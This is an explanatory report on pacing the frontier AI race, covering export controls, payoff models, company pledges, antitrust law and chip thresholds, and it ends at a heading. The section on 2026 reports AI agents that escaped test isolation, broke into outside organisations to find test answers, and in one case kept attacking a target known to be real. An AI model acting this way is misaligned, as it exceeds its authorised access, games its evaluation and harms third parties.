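# Export Controls, Legislation and Negotiated Pacing in the Frontier AI Race

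## What is the race in frontier AI, and what would it mean to govern it?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China build them, and each tries to reach new capabilities first. Both governments treat the outcome as a matter of economic and military power. Since mid-2026, leading developers and many politicians have argued for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping development. Governments already restrict AI chip exports and have begun to legislate at home. People disagree about whether such measures can manage the race or whether it requires a negotiated pacing agreement, in which two or more firms or states commit to limiting the speed.

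### The parties

The US government wants American companies to stay ahead. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it wrote that "It is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum in *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). It also promised stronger enforcement of controls on compute, the processing power, supplied mostly by specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. But in January 2026 it loosened one of those controls. It had presumed it would refuse exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, and it began judging applications case by case instead, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of openly released models. The Chinese government promotes domestic chips, software and algorithms, and encourages open-source cooperation abroad through its Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025.

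In the United States, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI develop frontier models, and most of them rely on chips that Nvidia designs. China's leading developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and Huawei designs chips meant to replace Nvidia's. The size of the American lead, measured as the time Chinese developers would need to match current American capability, is disputed.

Other countries matter because of their place in the supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips. Each is a choke point, a stage with so few suppliers that their governments can deny it to others. Countries in Southeast Asia and the Gulf host data centres whose chips foreign customers can use over a network. This remote access lets a company train models on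 chips it cannot import.

### Why chips are the easiest input to restrict

Developers need data to train a frontier model, researchers to devise the algorithms, chips to do the calculations and electricity to run the chips. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, points out that general ability has risen with computing power for over a decade, a regularity known as a scaling law. Training is only one use of the chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes how a developer divides the same stock between serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. A developer short of chips may therefore cut its safety research first.

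*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs. Large training runs often use thousands of chips in one data centre, which draws enough power to attract notice. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold from a buyer, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. A few firms dominate chip design, lithography and fabrication.

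Compute is not decisive just because it is easy to restrict. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of chip-centred policy, argues that such policy persists because agencies already know how to write thresholds and license shipments. A follower can also reduce the compute it needs by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Officials find chips hard to track after the sale. Export controls assume that someone can check who uses a chip, detect diversion through third countries and stop the buyer from renting equivalent power elsewhere. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

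### The race as a game

Suppose two parties, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or to race. The parties may be companies or states. Each cell in the table below gives A's payoff and then B's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these numbers to represent the view of people who favour racing.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

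A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not solve it, because each side would do better by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep theirs. The parties need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty.

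Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the payoffs. They lower mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe for both sides, and racing alone from 4 to 3, because arriving first may not bring dominance. They raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and perhaps the danger of war.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
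| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The new table is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. If A expects B to hold back, A now prefers to hold back too (5 against 3). If A expects B to race, A still prefers to race (1 against 0). Both outcomes are stable because neither side gains by changing course alone, and which one results depends on trust. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it puts the chance that B will do so above one third. If the payoff for racing alone were 4.5 instead of 3, the ranking of the outcomes would stay the same, but that chance would have to be above two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely only on the ranking.

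*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. Another remedy for a stag hunt is verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. If both sides want to hold back and their only obstacle is doubt about each other, good information may be enough.

Which payoff table fits frontier AI depends on how much the parties think the winner gains and how likely they think rushing is to cause disaster for everyone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so pausing alone always reduces its security. This formula leaves out the harm an uncontrolled system would do to both states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) focuses on this harm. It argues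 that a system able to overpower every army would be ruinous if its makers lost control of it, so the belief that motivates a state to race also gives it a reason not to. But the paper includes a case in which a government would race anyway. The government sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it abstains, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as ruin.

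*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that start from unequal positions, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough and race if they fear defeat more, especially when they are nearly level. In some cases the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races for a chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a laboratory experiment, where participants who lagged in a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The experiment is only weak evidence about how governments would act.

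### How rivals trade safety for speed

The tables make racing an all-or-nothing choice, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) competitors choose how much safety to give up. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winning team succeeds with probability equal to its own s, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

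Take first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win. The same cut adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero.

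When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead Δ over the second-strongest team: s = Δ/e, up to full safety. A leader tied with its closest rival takes no precautions. A wider lead allows more caution, which is one reason someone worried about safety might support measures that hold a follower back.

In the model, risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Openness about progress can therefore increase risk, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. More teams usually mean more risk, but they reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. In that case only weak teams take risks, and extra teams make a weak team less likely to win.

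Gan applies similar reasoning to the speed of development. Each laboratory gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan's calculation assumes that three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to about 4 percent. The assumed figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

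### The case for winning the race

Many American politicians and some company leaders think that the United States should win the race, not slow it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who disagree, reconstruct the argument from four premises: AI that matches the best humans in every field may be feasible soon; whoever controls it first could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else; a nation's security depends on who that is; and other states are already racing or soon will be. If all this is true, a country that holds back leaves the advantage to its rivals, and an authoritarian rival might use it to make its rule permanent. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a moratorium by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage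 to China". Roussel and colleagues report that it cited as evidence Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

People can hold this view without dismissing the dangers. Researchers learn to control advanced systems partly by studying them, and may soon use them to do safety research, so slowing frontier development could slow safety work too. Delay would also postpone medical and economic benefits. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, could turn a short lead into a long one, which would make being in second place more dangerous.

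Critics mainly dispute the second and fourth premises. A rival a few months behind might keep enough power to resist domination, and could steal or distil the leader's models. As for Chinese intentions, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found no support in public rhetoric or investment for the claim that China was racing towards human-level AI. They add that an American sprint could itself provoke such a race.

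### Why pacing became a political issue in 2026

Calls for restraint began before 2026. An open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Then, in summer 2026, two leading laboratories disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, had attacked real organisations during tests.

During a test of their hacking skills in July, OpenAI's models got past the controls that cut them off from the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to the test. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and listed pacing capabilities among the steps it might need to take. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents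 in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These models already had internet access because of a misconfiguration, and their instructions described the exercise as a simulation, so Anthropic blamed operational errors more than the models' aims. However, one model carried on after recognising that its target was real.

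By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had backed an AI slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) examines that proposal. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called on the US and Chinese governments to discuss it at their AI dialogue that month.

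### Four approaches and five tests

Firms can make agreements among themselves. On 29 September 2026, Nvidia and five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed.

Governments can use export controls, which are national rules that ban or license the supply of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers. The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China from October 2022. In January 2025 it extended them to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models, under a framework it later rescinded. In June 2026 it required licences for foreign access to two named families of Anthropic models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*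 (2026).

Domestic legislation binds developers within a government's own jurisdiction. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures. Amodei wants to go further by requiring outside testing and letting the government block unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

Finally, states can reach an agreement with each other. The terms each will accept depend on its no-deal outcome, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. Export controls and domestic laws can change that outcome, so a government may use them to prepare for a deal or in place of one.

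Five questions allow a comparison of measures as different as these:

1. Whom does the measure bind? In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit of a common rule is lost.
2. Does it slow the leader, or only the follower? Denying chips to a rival may lengthen a lead, but the leader remains free to spend that lead on going faster.
3. Does it make development safer? Extra time helps if developers use it to learn how to control their systems. Without such learning, delay can simply prolong exposure to systems that are already dangerous.
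4. How long does it last? A chip ban weakens as the target country builds its own industry, and a voluntary promise may last only as long as the signatories find it worth keeping.
5. Can anyone check compliance? A large data centre is hard to hide, but an inspector who has found one still has to establish what its chips are doing.

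## Can the companies set the pace by agreement among themselves?

Companies can act sooner than a legislature or two governments negotiating with each other. In 2026 employees of the leading American developers published an open letter about pacing, several chief executives endorsed an essay calling for it, and six companies signed an accord at the White House. None of the three limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Anthropic later slowed some of its own work without an agreement to do so.

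### What the companies and their staff promised in 2026

Anthropic raised the subject in June, in a post about how much of its development work its Claude models were already doing. Nolan (2026) reported that the company also urged an industry-wide pause as it was preparing to go public.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of frontier developers published the letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), 1,134 people had signed it that day, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller laboratories. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace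 the frontier of automated AI development", for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). None of them promised to slow down. The reasoning, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*, is that competition means pacing has to be collective, and that each party needs a way to check on the others.

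OpenAI supported the aim as a company. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it accepted that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to help build the mechanisms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also talked to the White House about preparing tools to let the government pace development later, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

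Amodei (2026) wanted to start sooner, and on 12 September gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei also argued that the 2023 call for a pause had been premature because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models do show such behaviour, and an extra year or two to study it could greatly reduce the danger.

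The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments.
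3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and it had evaluators at work by November. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps to a speed limit, but setting the limit is part of the second step, and Amodei did not specify a rate.

According to *AI*, a newsletter post about Amodei's plans (Parekh, 2026), Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with the call within hours. Their endorsements did not bind them to a rate or a date. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the others, disagreed.

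The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed on 29 September, is the nearest thing to a joint commitment. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Its text fills one page, with a second for the signatures of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

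- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should ensure that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the faults it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

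The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company could satisfy all four layers while training models as fast as its chips allow, if its controls kept up. The outside auditor is also a weaker check than the evaluators Amodei proposed, because the accord does not promise the auditor the kind of access an employee has. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

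### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining would begin in January instead of November, or later if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company wanted time to improve its security and its models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend.

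Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers may use the model immediately. Parekh notes that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff from capability research to safety and security. Amodei described these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

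Unlike the letter and the accord, both delays restrict speed directly, though it is hard to say by how much. The two-week wait applies only to the new model. Researchers can keep using its predecessor, so the company loses only the new model's extra help during that time. If a developer produced a new frontier model every four months, the wait would cover about an eighth of each cycle. The six-week postponement of pretraining is longer but happens only once. It delays the next model without slowing later work, and the company could use the free chips for other research in the meantime. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

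The announcement was partly an invitation to rivals to do the same. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked the next day whether anyone else would. In the first days of December, there was no public sign that any rival had matched either delay. It is too early to conclude that none will, but so far the example has not led to an agreement.

### Earlier designs for cooperation

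OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its 2018 charter. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The pledge covered the most dangerous point in a race, when rivals are nearly level. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was, and no other company had to make the same promise, so a leading company could not count on the pledge when deciding how cautiously to proceed.

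In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme with clearer triggers in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. When a model failed a test, its developer would pause specified research and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The open letter of March 2023, by contrast, had asked for an immediate pause of at least six months.

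Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to arrange a coordinated pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire the same auditor and commit to pausing when any of its clients' models failed, or be required by law to pause. A voluntary arrangement is the easiest to start but also the easiest to abandon. An agreement or a shared auditor would make developers' commitments firmer, but Alaga and Schuett warned that either might violate competition law.

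### Why agreements between rivals are fragile

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then at OpenAI, listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely: each company is confident that the others will cooperate, the reward for mutual restraint is high, a company that holds back while others race loses little, a company that races while others hold back gains little, and everyone suffers badly if everyone races. Each condition corresponds to something in a payoff table like those in the previous section. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggested that developers could promote these conditions by doing safety research together, opening their work to oversight, and rewarding high standards.

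Repetition can help too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma each company does better by racing, but companies that deal with one another for years can respond to a broken promise. Suppose that two companies face the first payoff table every quarter. Mutual restraint gives each of them 3, mutual racing gives 2, and a company that races while the other holds back gets 4. Each holds back until it sees the other race, after which both race for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a company gives to the next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's. Permanent restraint is then worth 3 / (1 − δ), and cheating is worth 4 + 2δ / (1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

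δ ≥ 1/2.

A company that cares at least half as much about the next quarter as about this one keeps its promise. But this assumes that the other side notices cheating after one quarter. If it takes k quarters, the cheat collects 4 in each of them, and the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ 1/2.

With δ = 0.8, a company would keep an agreement if cheating were discovered within three quarters, but break it if discovery took four.

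An AI company can use a better training method or a powerful model internally for months before outsiders learn of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News reports that METR reached this estimate because Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff. Rivals could not have worked it out from Anthropic's products. Problems can also stay hidden. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company months before the first hacking incidents. Amodei's first step matters to the second because evaluators inside each company would discover such progress and problems sooner, though only while the company lets them in.

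The weight δ may also be small, because it depends partly on whether rivals will still be able to punish a cheat next quarter. If recursive self-improvement turned a short lead into a permanent one, rivals who resumed racing could not catch up. A company that saw a 40 percent chance of this each quarter could not have a δ above 0.6, even if it were otherwise perfectly patient. It would keep the agreement only if the others could detect cheating within a single quarter. Agreements between companies are therefore weakest when AI is advancing fastest, which is also when the case for pacing is strongest.

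Investors usually add to the pressure to race. They have paid for future growth, and a company that slows down may lose customers and find it harder to raise money for chips. OpenAI faced both pressures in September. Basu reports that Altman postponed its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its share sale shortly before it announced its delay, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. So investors do not always punish caution, at least when the delay is short and the company is near the front. One day's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a delay of a year, or to a rival overtaking Anthropic because of it.

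Newcomers can undo an agreement that the existing companies keep. When the leaders hold back, a smaller company has a better chance to catch up, and it can hire their researchers and rent chips. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and now works at his own company, Safe Superintelligence. He and staff of Thinking Machines, another young laboratory, signed the July letter, but neither company signed the White House accord. Microsoft didn't sign the accord either, although Nadella had endorsed the September call. Adding members would bring more companies into the agreement but make a breach more likely. If each member independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all of them kept it would be 53 percent with six members and 35 percent with ten.

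No Chinese developer signed the accord either. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so an agreement confined to American companies could slow its members by only a limited amount before they lost that lead. A company that wants to leave such an agreement can also give China as its reason, whatever its real motive. American companies cannot settle this among themselves, and Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

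### How competition law treats a promise to slow down

Even companies that trusted one another might not be legally free to make a pacing agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade".

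Courts read the section as a ban on unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, above all agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, so a prosecutor has to prove only that the agreement existed. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A company convicted of a criminal violation can be fined $100 million or more, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers and competitors can sue for three times their losses.

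An agreement to train models more slowly, or to release them later, looks like a restriction of output. It also restricts competition in research, and the government has challenged that kind of restriction before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development and installation of pollution controls. They settled the case that year by accepting a court order that forbade such agreements. The carmakers allegedly wanted to avoid an expense, whereas AI developers would say that they wanted to protect the public, but that motive might not be a legal defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider that argument, which is very close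 to the main argument for pacing. Companies may defend an agreement by showing that it improves competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

Much of what the companies did in 2026 carries less antitrust risk. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so Anthropic would not violate it by independently delaying its own model. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine allows competitors to jointly ask the government for legislation, even legislation that would restrict competition, and it covers the request in the July letter. The audits in the White House accord resemble ordinary safety standards, which courts usually judge by the rule of reason. The regular meetings carry more risk, because companies that discuss standards could also exchange training schedules. Public invitations to coordinate can be risky too. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher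 of newspaper inserts, after the company used a call with investors to signal terms on which it would stop competing with its rival on price. A company's announcement that it will slow down if its competitors do the same could raise a similar question.

The president's signature does not protect the companies from antitrust liability. During the 1930s several oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) the Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. The Justice Department can tell companies by letter in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but private parties can still sue.

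Congress could solve the antitrust problem by exempting a defined pacing agreement from the Sherman Act. It could also limit the pace of development itself, since companies that each obey a law are not conspiring. The Defense Production Act offers a partial model for an exemption. It lets the president or a delegated official sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. Companies that keep to the agreement then have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. That agreement was meant to increase supply, and it is uncertain whether one meant to slow AI development would qualify.

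### Should the companies decide?

The case for letting companies set the pace rests on their speed and knowledge. Anthropic had outside evaluators at work within about two months of proposing them, long before Congress could have passed a law requiring them. Its staff know which experiments make models more capable and which make them safer, a distinction that would be hard for a legislator to write into law. A company can also try a rule, such as the 14-day wait, and change it if it fails.

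In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that a company can influence its competitors by example, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He says good researchers prefer to work for responsible companies. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that competitors then become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. This evidence comes from a chief executive's own experience, and it is most persuasive for practices that require little sacrifice relative to the staff they attract, such as publishing safety research. Giving up a lead is a larger sacrifice. Amodei also concedes that a company has most influence when it is ahead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

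Critics such as David Karpf, who studies political communication, argue that the companies should not make this decision. People who had no say in choosing the companies' executives would bear much of the harm from an accident, and would wait longer for medical and economic benefits if development slowed. The executives have a financial interest in how much risk to accept and how long to delay. A leading company could also choose a pace that suits its own products or burdens smaller competitors, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was acting out of caution or self-interest. This objection applies even if the agreement is lawful and effective.

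Advocates of pacing concede part of this objection. In September Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and in November he proposed legislation that would bind every developer near the frontier. The employees who signed the July letter had also addressed their request to the US government, not to their employers.

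## How do export controls on AI work, and what do they restrict now?

Unlike a company's promise, which binds only that company, export controls bind every supplier that US law can reach, including many foreign ones. Since 2022, the United States has used them to restrict China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them.

### The supply chain and its choke points

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia use specialised software to design an AI chip, arranging billions of transistors, and send the layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry builds the circuits in many layers on a silicon wafer. Lithography machines use light to project each layer's pattern, and other machines deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough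 for it to work without waiting. After packaging, the chips go into servers in a data centre, whose owner uses them or rents them out.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Governments that can deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands; United States through American parts |
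| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan; United States through machines and software |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Data centres | Operators in many countries | Host country; United States through the chips |

Many countries can host data centres, so they are not a choke point in themselves. But their operators depend on chips from the earlier stages, so the United States can set conditions on how they use those chips.

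A ban on chips takes effect at once, while a ban on chipmaking machines works more slowly, by making it harder for China to produce replacements. The machine ban also depends on allies, whose companies could otherwise sell China what American companies may not. In January 2023, three months after the United States acted alone, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict their own toolmakers, according to The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy. Their rules remained looser than the American ones on which machines were banned, which Chinese companies were cut off and whether engineers could service equipment already in China.

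### How US law reaches goods made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls. It keeps a list of goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to send to restricted destinations. BIS publishes in advance how it will judge applications. Under a presumption of denial it refuses nearly all of them, under case-by-case review it weighs each one, and under a presumption of approval it grants most. The government can therefore loosen a control considerably by changing how it reviews applications, without taking anything off the list.

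BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations, and suppliers need a licence to provide them with American goods or technology. The first Trump administration added Huawei in 2019, with little effect. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Wire China that suppliers argued their goods were not US exports because they had not been shipped from the United States.

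In 2020 the administration closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. For example, if TSMC uses American machines to make a processor in Taiwan for Huawei, it needs a licence from BIS to deliver the processor, even though the processor never enters the United States. A foundry that ignored the rule would risk penalties and the loss of the American equipment it depends on.

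Since November 2023, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, any other country under a US arms embargo, or Macau, even if the chips are going to a subsidiary elsewhere. Some exporters doubted whether this requirement had survived later rule changes, but BIS confirmed that it had in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

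### Which chips need a licence

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the definition:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, and the 2 counts these separately. Manufacturers usually count them separately too, so anyone can estimate a chip's TPP by multiplying the speed on its datasheet by the bit length. For 16-bit calculations, Nvidia's H100 and its weaker H20 come out as follows:

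- H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,400

The main threshold is 4,800. The H100 scores more than three times that, and the H20 scores half of it. Including the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter numbers. For example, the H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but its TPP is the same either way.

If this were the only threshold, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining more, smaller chips. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a density of at least 5.92 falls under the strictest control if its TPP is at least 1,600. The H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but better memory, has a density of about 19. Its TPP is almost ten times the 1,600 threshold, according to the Institute for Progress'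 *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

Milder controls apply to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just short of both sets of thresholds, with an unrounded TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, which matters most for training. When a trained model answers users, the limit is more often how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. The H20 has fast memory, so it is much more useful for running models than you would expect from its TPP.

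### Three years of tightening

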